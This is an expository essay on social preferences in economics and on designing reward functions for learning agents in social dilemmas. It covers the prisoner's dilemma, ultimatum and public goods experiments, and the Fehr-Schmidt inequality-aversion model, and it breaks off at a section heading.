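# Social Preferences and the Problem of Specifying Rewards in Social Dilemmas

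## Payoffs, preferences and rewards

Social preferences are concerns about other people's payoffs, intentions or treatment that affect a person's choices. Economists study them mainly through small experiments in which strangers divide money, pay into a common fund or decide whether to trust one another. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) reviewed two decades of this work in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* and concluded that concern for fairness and for other people strongly motivates a substantial share of participants. Many others behaved selfishly even when helping would have cost them little.

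This matters in practice to computer scientists because a program that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. Somebody has to write that rule or estimate it from behaviour. The easy choice is to count the money, points or apples each party receives. That count omits much of what people want, so it mispredicts what they do. When several learning programs share an environment, using this count as the reward can also leave all of them worse off than necessary.

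### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is a situation in which the result of one player's choice depends on what the others choose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, specifying a game requires a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a function that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would give the player a higher number, given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by switching alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and some games have several.

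The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Without the story, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, neither knowing what the other will do, and they receive these sums (the row player's comes first):

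| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player cares only about their own money. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She earns more by defecting whatever he does, so game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have received 4 each if both had cooperated.

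Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either gains by defecting (6 instead of 4). If only one cooperates, that player gains by defecting (1 instead of 0). If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0.

The table gives each player two reasons to defect. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, call the preference for 6 over 4 greed and the preference for 1 over 0 fear. They define a game as a *social dilemma* if it has at least one of the two, each player prefers mutual cooperation to both mutual defection and cooperating alone, and mutual cooperation gives the pair a higher total than a lone defection does (here 8 against 6). The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, while the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together but either can settle for a hare,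 has only fear.

### Material payoff and utility

The case for defecting depends on the clause "cares only about her own money". A *material payoff* is what a player receives in money, points or apples, leaving aside any concern for others. *Utility* is a number that represents everything the player cares about in an outcome. Game theory uses utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that what it represents "may be anything at all". Its example is a pair of saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants to feed those of Bogota. An aid agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. The entry presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, though neither woman is selfish.

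Conversely, two people can face the money table above without being in a prisoner's dilemma, if each cares what happens to the other. Their cooperation is then consistent with game theory, because their preferences make it a different game from the one on the experimenter's instruction sheet.

A theorist who can choose utilities freely can explain any behaviour, so economists long refused to explain puzzling results by changing the preferences they assumed. Fehr and Schmidt grant that this refusal once made sense, but reply that experiments can now distinguish one motive from another. Their reply depends on the quality of those experiments, and it requires anyone who proposes a social preference to define it precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.

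The simplest one to write down is unconditional altruism. Let a player's utility be her own material payoff plus *w* times the other player's, whatever the other has done. The row player's utilities become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4 + 4*w* | 6*w* |
| **Row defects** | 6 | 1 + *w* |

She cooperates with a cooperator if 4 + 4*w* is at least 6, so *w* must be at least 1/2. She cooperates with a defector if 6*w* is at least 1 + *w*, so *w* must be at least 1/5. Each threshold is her loss from cooperating divided by his gain. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers her payoff by 2 and raises his by 4, while cooperating with a defector lowers hers by 1 and raises his by 5. An altruist who considers only these gains and losses will therefore cooperate at a lower *w* with someone who is exploiting her than with someone who is cooperating.

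A weight above 1/5 removes the fear from the game, and a weight above 1/2 also removes the greed. Between these weights, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Leaving aside an equilibrium in which both players randomise, one player ends up cooperating and the other defecting. Moderate altruism on both sides therefore raises the pair's total payoff from 2 to 6, but the defector gets all 6.

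Xu and colleagues define the *altruism level* of a game as the smallest weight at which some equilibrium without randomising is also best for the group. If "best" means the largest total, the level here is 1/2. They later use logarithms of payoffs, which give different thresholds. The weight *w* multiplies the other player's money, which can be counted. Weighting his utility would be harder to interpret, because in standard game theory, comparisons between one person's utility numbers and another's have no meaning.

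Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which subjects divided tokens with another person at varying rates of exchange into money. A constant *w* above zero fits only the minority, about 20 percent, who chose as if they were maximising a sum of the two payoffs, possibly a weighted one. About 30 percent equalised the payoffs, and almost half gave away no significant amount.

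### Outcomes and intentions

The preference of the people who equalised is not altruism, because they value another person's gain when he is behind them but may resent it when he is ahead. It is called *inequality aversion*, or inequity aversion in many papers, and Fehr and Schmidt gave a short formula for it in 1999. Altruism and inequality aversion are both preferences over how payoffs are distributed, and a person who has only such preferences will choose the same way between two distributions however they came about. If a partner's defection leaves her with nothing, she does not care whether he meant to defect or pressed the wrong key.

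It does make a difference to most people. *Reciprocity* is a willingness to give up some of one's own material payoff to help those who are kind and hurt those who are unkind, and whether an act was kind depends on what the person who did it believed and intended. An ordinary game cannot represent this because it assigns utilities only to outcomes. Psychological game theory extends ordinary game theory so that utility may also depend on beliefs, and Matthew Rabin built his 1993 model of kindness on it. Reciprocity in this sense also differs from tit-for-tat between people who expect to meet again, because someone who returns a favour to secure the next one is pursuing her own long-term material payoff.

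### More players, more time

Few real dilemmas involve only two people making one choice each. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard division of many-person dilemmas into two kinds. In a *public goods dilemma*, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares, as when farmers turn out each year to maintain an irrigation channel. A farmer defects by staying at home. In a *commons dilemma*, an individual is tempted by a personal benefit that depletes something everyone shares, such as the stock of a local fishery. A fisher defects by taking too much.

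Reinforcement learning trains a program to handle such situations without telling it what to do. The program, or *agent*, observes the state of its world, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its long-run total reward. This total usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number a little below 1. If γ is 0.9, a fish ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a fish now.

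A *Markov game* puts several such agents in one world. At every step, all the agents act, their joint action and the current state determine the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In a fishery, the state would include the boats and the remaining stock, the actions would be to cast a net or hold off, and the reward would be the catch. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with only one state. Larger games have no "cooperate" action, and an agent has to learn a whole policy of restraint or greed. Hughes and colleagues therefore define a *sequential social dilemma* by comparing the average returns of cooperating and defecting policies.

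The discounted total does for a learning agent what utility does for a player, in that it ranks the possible courses of events and the agent tries to get the one that ranks highest. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a set of preferences can take this form. Four of their conditions are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Someone who meets them can compare any two prospects and never prefers in a circle. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not change her ranking, and some gamble between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good to her as one in the middle. These guarantee a utility for every complete history. A fifth condition makes it possible to pay that utility out step by step:

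*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *t* is a single event, *h* is the history that follows it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the event, and γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. The reward for an event cannot depend on what else happens.

Social preferences easily violate this condition. Suppose a woman and her partner are picking apples, and her utility is her own total minus any amount by which she trails him. Her utility is 1 if she picks 1 and he picks none, and also 1 if she picks 2 and he picks 3. If he picks one extra apple at the start of each history, they finish level in the first and her utility is still 1, but in the second she trails by 2 and her utility falls to 0. The formula requires two histories of equal utility to stay equal when the same event precedes both, so no fixed reward for "partner picks an apple" can represent her preference. A designer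 can fix this by including both running totals in the state, so that the reward can depend on who is ahead.

### Two tasks

A utility function describes preferences that someone already has, whereas a designer gives a reward function to an agent. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which the designer has the preferences and the agent does the learning. For social preferences, this separation creates two tasks that papers in this field often conflate. The first is to represent what people care about, and a proposal succeeds if it matches their choices and judgements. Fehr and Schmidt read all the economic models this way, as attempts to explain behaviour, and set aside any advice they might imply. The second task is to choose a reward that makes artificial agents cooperate, which is judged by what the agents do after learning.

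Representing people's preferences accurately can conflict with getting them good outcomes. Suppose two people each put a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff and send learning agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. If the rewards match these preferences, an agent whose opponent cooperates gets 6 for defecting and 5.2 for cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and one of the two people is liable to end up with nothing. Raising the weight in the rewards to 0.6 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does, but it misstates how much the two people care about each other's payoffs.

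*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) continues work on the second task. It combines altruistic and fairness terms in the rewards of separately learning agents to get them to cooperate in public goods dilemmas, and notes that reward design is hard even for a single agent. A simpler option is to reward every agent with the group's total, which sets *w* to 1. In the table above, an agent rewarded this way gets 8 for cooperating and 6 for defecting if its partner cooperates, and 6 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if its partner defects. Hughes and colleagues warn that in longer games this reward leads to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that shares in everything its partners earn may never learn to do any of the work.

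## Rejected offers in the ultimatum game

Other people's concern for fairness complicates the design of an agent even if its owner doesn't care about fairness. Suppose a program bargains for someone who wants only money. Its reward can be the money it earns for him, but it will earn little if it treats the people it bargains with as equally selfish. The ultimatum game is the simplest setting in which treating them this way loses money.

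In the ultimatum game, two strangers play once, anonymously, to divide a sum of money. One, the *proposer*, offers the other, the *responder*, a share. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. According to Güth and Kocher's *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013), Güth wanted to start from the simplest possible model of bargaining, and the organisers of a 1977 workshop gave him 1,000 German marks to begin experiments.

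If both players care only about money and the proposer knows this, backward reasoning solves the game. The responder prefers any positive amount to nothing, so she accepts any positive offer, and he offers the smallest one possible. The game has many other Nash equilibria. In one, she plans to refuse anything under half, and he offers half. But a responder who cared only about money would not carry out that threat if he offered less. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if it contains no such empty threats, and here the subgame-perfect outcome is that she accepts the smallest positive offer.

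### Offers and refusals

Real proposers offer far more. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from seven countries. Of these, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and about 4 percent were below 20 percent. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) draws on several meta-analyses and reports an average offer of 41.5 percent, with exactly half the most common. Responders refuse 16 percent of all offers. They rarely refuse half, but they refuse an offer below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, according to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 review.

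A rejection is harder to explain away than a generous offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives up money by cooperating raises the pair's total, so she might care only about efficiency. But a responder who rejects a positive offer lowers both the total and her own payoff. She is also not building a reputation, because the proposer does not know who she is.

Some economists have attributed refusals to slow learning. Refusing a small offer costs the responder little, so even a selfish responder might take a long time to stop doing it, while proposers, who lose a lot when an offer is refused, would soon learn to offer more. Simulations of this process often take thousands of rounds to come close to the selfish prediction. In their review, Fehr and Schmidt reply that the responder only has to choose between some money and none, and that it is hard to believe so many people would get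 such a simple decision wrong.

A large offer may reflect generosity, or it may come from a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused. Güth and Kocher report that, given how responders behave, a proposer earns most by offering either about 40 percent or half. Experimenters separate the two motives with the *dictator game*, in which the recipient cannot refuse. The average gift then falls to between 10 and 25 percent, according to the 2006 review, so caution explains part of what proposers offer in ultimatum games, but not all of it. In another variant, by Ramzi Suleiman, a refusal destroyed only part of the money, and each player kept the same fraction of what the proposal would have given them. Proposers offered much more when a refusal destroyed more.

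### Higher stakes

Perhaps people refuse offers only because a few dollars do not matter to them. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in Indonesia, where she could raise the stake to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Fehr and Schmidt tabulated offers from her experiment and from two others that compared a low stake with a high one:

| Country | Stake | Offers of 40 to 50 percent | Offers below 20 percent |
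|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia | 200,000 rupiah | 57% | 5% |
| United States | $10 | 83% | 0% |
| United States | $100 | 74% | 4% |
| Slovakia | 60 koruna | 75% | 0.4% (below 25 percent) |
| Slovakia | 1,500 koruna | 69% | 8% (below 25 percent) |

Most proposers still offered close to half at the higher stake, but in all three countries such offers became somewhat less common and low offers somewhat more common. The Indonesian and American groups had fewer than 40 proposers each, so the differences there could be due to chance.

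Cameron found responders more willing to accept a given percentage when the stake was high. But proposers rarely made low offers, so experimenters had few chances to see whether responders would reject them. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much larger stakes than earlier researchers and a design that drew out many low offers. As the stakes rose, the rejection rate approached zero.

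People seem to refuse offers less often as refusing costs them more money, but the cost at which they stop refusing is still high by everyday standards. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that American responders have refused offers of 20 percent of $400. Most bargains that people make, or might delegate to a program, involve less than three months' income.

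### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all of these participants were university students, and even among students the expected offer differs by country. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran ten rounds with changing partners, the most common offer stayed at half in the United States and Slovenia, but settled at 40 percent in Israel and at 40 and 45 percent in Japan. Israeli and Japanese responders also rejected offers less often, so a selfish proposer there had reason to offer less.

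In a study by Henrich and colleagues, twelve field researchers ran anonymous games for substantial sums in 15 small-scale societies: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn horticulturalists, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers. The selfish prediction failed in every society, but behavior varied far more between these groups than it does between student populations. The average offer was 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru, 38 percent among the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, 51 percent among the Ache of Paraguay and 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one offer in 21.

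Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working together, and these two features accounted for much of this variation. A Lamaleran whale hunt takes 20 people or more, and the hunters have elaborate rules for dividing the catch, whereas the Machiguenga cooperate little outside the family. An individual's sex, age, education or wealth did not consistently predict how they played. Fifteen societies are too few to show which feature causes what, but the results do show that an agent trained on American responders would give away too much among the Machiguenga.

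It would also be wrong for the Au and the Gnau. Some proposers there offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers. In both societies, accepting a gift puts the receiver in a subordinate position and obliges her to repay it whenever the giver chooses.

### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

Fehr and Schmidt express inequality aversion with two weights. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, her utility is

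*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The expression max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she is not behind. Alpha (α) is therefore the weight she puts on being behind, and beta (β) the weight she puts on being ahead. With *n* players, she compares herself with each of the others in turn and averages the results:

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

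The sums run over everyone except player *i*. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps inequality from mattering more just because the group is larger. Suppose three people receive 10, 6 and 2, and the person who receives 6 has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. She is 4 behind one person and 4 ahead of the other, so her utility is 6 − 1 × 4/2 − 0.6 × 4/2 = 2.8, which does not depend on the gap of 8 between the other two.

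Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. They require α to be at least β because people mind being behind more than being ahead. When George Loewenstein and colleagues asked subjects to rank ways to divide money with someone else, the subjects strongly disliked getting less than the other person. Many also disliked getting more, but less intensely.

A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they hardly affect the equilibrium in the games the paper covers. They also keep β below 1, which excludes people who would throw away money just to reduce their lead. A player who is ahead and throws away a dollar loses 1 and narrows the gap by 1, which is worth β to her, so she would be willing to do it if β were 1. Giving the dollar to the other player narrows the gap by 2, so she is willing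 to do that once β reaches 0.5.

Alpha has no upper limit. A person who is behind will pay a dollar to cut the other's payoff by *d* dollars if α(*d* − 1) is at least 1, or equivalently if *d* is at least (1 + α)/α. If α is 1, each dollar she spends must cut the other's payoff by at least $2, but if α is 4, a cut of $1.25 is enough. Some people's choices in experiments imply an α that high.

The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome, which is reasonable for strangers who get their roles by chance and their money from the experimenter. It fits less well when players have earned their roles. Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly any proposers then offered half, and offers clustered around a third.

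### The smallest acceptable offer

The formula implies a minimum share that each responder will accept. Let the sum be 1 and the offer *s*, with *s* below one half. If she accepts, she gets *s*, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts if

*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold is 0 for someone who does not mind being behind. It rises quickly at first, to 0.2 at an α of 1/3 and 0.3 at an α of 3/4, then approaches one half but never reaches it. An offer above one half gives the responder *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is positive for any β below 1. The formula therefore implies that she always accepts such an offer, which does not fit the Au and Gnau responders who turned them down.

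Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α to match how often responders refuse offers of different sizes, and a distribution of β to match what proposers offer. Thirty percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. For β, 30 percent have 0, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. Since α cannot be smaller than β, these proportions also settle which weights go together:

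| Share of people | α | Smallest offer accepted | β | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | anything | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The last column takes into account which offers responders will refuse. A proposer who cares only about money, and who knows these proportions but not which kind of responder he faces, needs to compare only offers equal to the thresholds. An offer between two thresholds costs him more than the lower one, and no additional responders accept it.

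| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest coin | 30% | almost 1 | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 5/9 | 0.56 |

The selfish proposer offers a third and expects to earn 0.60. A proposer with the same preferences who believed that responders were selfish too would offer the smallest coin and earn half as much. Both proposers have the right reward function for a selfish owner, and their offers and earnings differ only because they believe different things about other people.

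A proposer with a β of 0.25 has a much closer decision. His expected utility is 0.528 if he offers 4/9 and 0.525 if he offers 1/3. He would switch to the lower offer if his β fell below 0.235, so this row of the table is very sensitive to the exact value chosen for β.

Fehr and Schmidt set the weights to fit ultimatum games, so agreement with those games is a weak test, and other economists have disputed the calibration. The fit is also uneven. If all proposers make their best offers, the average offer should be 43 percent, close to the 41.5 percent that Schank and Miller give, and the average threshold should be 22 percent, against 27 percent in their figures. But only selfish proposers would risk a refusal, and only one responder in ten would refuse them, so responders should turn down 3 percent of all offers, whereas they actually turn down 16 percent. Real proposers evidently misjudge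 responders, or gamble, more than this calculation assumes.

### Fair-minded people in markets

A better test is whether the same weights work in other games. In a market experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made offers at once and a single responder could take only the highest. Within five or six rounds, competition drove the winning offer to almost the whole sum. The formula predicts this whatever the players' weights. A losing proposer gets nothing and falls behind the responder anyway, so even someone who hates inequality does better by outbidding the rest.

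When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, they accept very little. Güth and two colleagues ran such a game with five responders, and by the last round 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. On Fehr and Schmidt's figures, a group of five has an 83 percent chance of including somebody with an α of 0. That person will take any offer, so the others can't prevent an unequal result by refusing. The same figures also give roughly the levels of cooperation observed in public goods experiments with and without punishment.

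An observer who saw people only in these markets would conclude that they cared about nothing but money. A designer who estimated their preferences there and then sent an agent to bargain with them one at a time would make the same mistake as a selfish proposer who expects responders to accept any positive offer.

### Gifts between nothing and half

The formula fails in the dictator game. Each dollar that a dictator gives away costs him 1 and narrows his lead by 2, which is worth 2β to him. This trade-off is the same for every dollar until the payoffs are equal, so he should give nothing if his β is below 0.5 and half if it is above 0.5. With the calibrated figures, the formula predicts that 60 percent of people give nothing and 40 percent give half, for an average of 20 percent. That average is about right, but many people give amounts in between. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and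 colleagues, about 60 percent of dictators did so. Andreoni and Miller found only about 20 percent in between, with about 40 percent at each extreme.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the failure and attribute it to the straight-line penalty. If the penalty grows faster than the lead does, the first dollars a dictator gives away reduce his penalty more than later ones, and he may stop partway. Suppose the penalty is half the square of his lead. With a sum of 1 to divide, his utility is 0.5 if he gives either nothing or half, and reaches its maximum of 0.625 if he gives a quarter. This change makes the formula harder to work with.

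The model has another limit when stakes are high. If the sum is *M* dollars instead of 1, accepting a share *s* is worth *M*[*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)]. Because *M* doesn't change the sign of this value, a responder who refuses 20 percent of $10 should also refuse 20 percent of a much larger sum, but the responders Andersen and colleagues studied did not behave this way.

At about the same time, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a rival model in *ERC* (2000). In their model, a person cares about her own payoff and her share of the total, and for any given payoff she is happiest with a share of exactly 1/*n*. The penalty for an unequal share need not be linear, so the model allows intermediate gifts. With two players it usually agrees with Fehr and Schmidt's model, but with three it can differ sharply. The woman who receives 6 while the others receive 10 and 2 has exactly a third of the total,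 so in this model the inequality does not bother her.

The two models also make different predictions when a refusal destroys only part of the money. Suppose that after a refusal both players keep a tenth of what the proposal would have given them. Refusing then lowers the responder's payoff without changing her share of the total, so Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts that she accepts every offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, refusing shrinks the gap between the players along with her payoff, and her threshold stays at α/(1 + 2α). Suleiman's results fit Fehr and Schmidt's prediction better, because proposers offered more as refusals became more destructive, and they would have had no reason to do so if responders never refused.

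### Moral rules and spite

Besides inequality aversion, a responder might refuse an offer because she follows a moral rule of acting as she would want everyone to act. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, put both motives into one utility function. They keep α and β and add a weight κ, between 0 and 1, on what a person would earn if the other player used the same strategy as she does, which leaves a weight of 1 − κ on what she actually earns. So that both players can use the same strategy, they have each person choose both an offer and a threshold before learning her role.

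The rule gives her a reason to offer more. It also gives her a reason not to refuse what she would herself have offered, because two people who refused such offers would always end up with nothing. The rule by itself gives her no reason to refuse a low offer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that when κ is below 1, she refuses some positive offers if and only if α is above zero. If she values money in proportion to its amount and her own offer is at least as high as her threshold, the threshold becomes α/(1 − κ + 2α), which is Fehr and Schmidt's expression when κ is zero. With an α of 0.5, increasing κ from 0 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 25 to about 29 percent.

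They conclude that morality amplifies the dislike of being behind, but this result depends on how they divide up the weights. In their setup, κ reduces the value of the money she gives up by refusing but leaves α at full strength. If κ reduced both equally, it would cancel out and the threshold would not move. The finding that the rule by itself cannot produce refusals does not depend on this choice.

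They then estimated the weights from the choices of 96 participants in an earlier Dutch experiment and sorted the participants into three types. One type, 29 percent of the sample, has an α of 0.13 and a β of 0.22. According to the model, these people would give away nearly 40 percent as dictators and would refuse very low offers. Another 33 percent put no clear weight on inequality and would accept anything. The remaining 38 percent have an α of 0.28 and a β of −0.30, so they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. They would give nothing as dictators but would also refuse low offers.

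The estimates are rough. The standard error on the first type's α is 0.08, and the average predicted threshold is 3 percent of the sum, compared with about 33 percent in an experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues. But that experiment also found high thresholds among both people who gave half as dictators and people who gave nothing. A refusal is therefore good evidence that a responder minds being behind, but poor evidence of how she would treat someone who is behind her. An agent needs to know how she would treat that person if it has to divide money on her behalf, but not if it only has to make her an acceptable offer.

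Economists have often called refusals "altruistic punishment", on the theory that a proposer who has lost his money will treat the next person better. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested whether the label is accurate by studying people who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory. These people refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group did. Participants who described themselves as altruistic on a questionnaire did refuse more often, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on that questionnaire than the other participants.

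## Public goods with and without punishment

Rules can make fair-minded people act selfishly outside competitive markets too. In public goods experiments, most participants end up contributing nothing, but the same people contribute far more once they can fine one another. To predict whether a reward function will make agents cooperate, a designer therefore needs to know the rules they act under and which other agents they will meet.

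### Contributions in the final round

In a public goods game, each of *n* players starts with *y* tokens, and all of them decide at once how many to put into a common project. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, her material payoff is

*x*ᵢ = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* Σⱼ *g*ⱼ

The sum includes her own contribution. The number *a* is the *marginal return*, the amount every member receives for each token in the project, and it lies between 1/*n* and 1. She loses 1 − *a* on each token she gives, but the group as a whole gains because *a* is above 1/*n*. With four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4, each player earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything. If one player keeps her tokens while the other three give all of theirs, she earns 44 and they earn 24 each.

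Fehr and Schmidt pooled the final rounds of a dozen such treatments, with 1,042 subjects. By the final round, players understand the game best and have no later rounds to think about. On average, 73 percent contributed nothing, ranging from 54 to 89 percent across the treatments. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) reviewed three decades of research and concluded that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that purely selfish people are a minority, even though these final-round results look like strong evidence for selfishness.

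Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to the four-player game described above. After seeing what the others had contributed, each member could buy punishment points against them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the buyer 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. A selfish player would not buy points in the last round, so selfish players who reasoned backwards would contribute nothing in any round. The same subjects played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The computer listed the other members' contributions in random order so that nobody could build a reputation.

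In the final round, between 53 and 75 percent of participants contributed nothing when there was no punishment. With punishment, 82.5 percent contributed all 20 tokens in groups that stayed together for the ten rounds. Fehr and Schmidt try to explain the 82.5 percent figure, which they round to 80 percent. It comes from only ten groups, in the treatment most favourable to cooperation. Across all the treatments with punishment, average contributions ranged from 50 to 95 percent of the endowment.

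### How one selfish player stops the rest

Fehr and Schmidt explain both results with the utility function they fitted to ultimatum games. In this function, α is the weight a player puts on earning less than others, and β is the weight on earning more. Their Proposition 4 covers the game without punishment.

A player who is ahead of everyone else loses 1 − *a* in money by giving one more token. Every member receives the same *a* from it, so her lead over each of the others shrinks by 1, which is worth β to her. Giving is worth less to her if she is behind some of them. A player for whom *a* + β is below 1 therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. When the marginal return *a* is 0.5, a player contributes only if β is above 0.5.

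A high β is still not enough if other members give nothing. Suppose *k* members contribute nothing and the rest all contribute the same amount. A contributor who takes back one token gains 1 − *a* in money. She also catches up by 1 with each of the *k* free riders, which is worth α*k*/(*n* − 1), but moves ahead of the other contributors, which costs her β(*n* − *k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). She leaves the token in the project only if this cost is at least as large as the two gains together, and that condition simplifies to

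*k*/(*n* − 1) ≤ (*a* + β − 1)/(α + β)

Suppose every member of a group of four has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, and the marginal return is 0.5. A member who takes back a token gains 0.50 and loses 0.60, so they can all go on contributing. If one member is replaced by someone who cares only about money, the newcomer contributes nothing. Each of the other three then gains 0.50 + 0.33 by taking back a token and loses only 0.40, so all three stop contributing, although their own preferences have not changed.

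Because α is at least β and β is below 1, the right-hand side of the condition cannot exceed *a*/2. If *k*/(*n* − 1) is above *a*/2, nobody contributes, however high the other members' β, meaning however strongly they dislike being ahead. In a group of four with one free rider, *k*/(*n* − 1) is 1/3, so nobody contributes if the marginal return *a* is below 2/3.

Larger groups with a high return can tolerate a free rider if the other members do not mind being exploited too much. In a group of ten with a marginal return of 0.75 and one selfish member, if the other nine have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.219 and the left-hand side is 1/9, so they can keep contributing. But if one of the nine dislikes being exploited more and has an α of 4, her right-hand side is only 0.076, which is below 1/9, so she stops. With two people contributing nothing, the left-hand side rises to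 0.222, and the remaining eight, who would have tolerated one free rider, stop as well.

The condition is easier to meet when the marginal return is higher, and Mark Isaac and James Walker's experiments fit this. In their experiments, 83 percent of participants contributed nothing at a return of 0.3, compared with 57 percent at a return of 0.75.

In a typical experiment, with four players and a return of 0.5, full contribution is possible only if all four have a β above 0.5. In the calibrated distribution 40 percent of people do, so the chance is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 percent. Even those groups have a second equilibrium in which nobody gives. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone contributes nothing. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since 27 percent contributed something. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that random variation in people's choices may explain much of the gap.

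Their model also cannot describe how contributions change before the final round, because it deals only with equilibria. Contributions usually start much higher than they end. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute less than the others. A small shortfall in each round is enough to produce a large decline. If everyone began at 10 tokens and then gave four-fifths of the previous round's average, they would be giving about 1.3 tokens by the tenth round.

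Proposition 4 also covers the prisoner's dilemma, which is a public goods game with two players who must give everything or nothing. If one player is selfish and the other has a high enough β, both defect when they move at the same time. If the selfish player moves first and the other can see what he did, he does better to cooperate, because she will match his choice. Two experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite found much more cooperation among first movers than among people who moved simultaneously.

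### How one person can make everyone contribute

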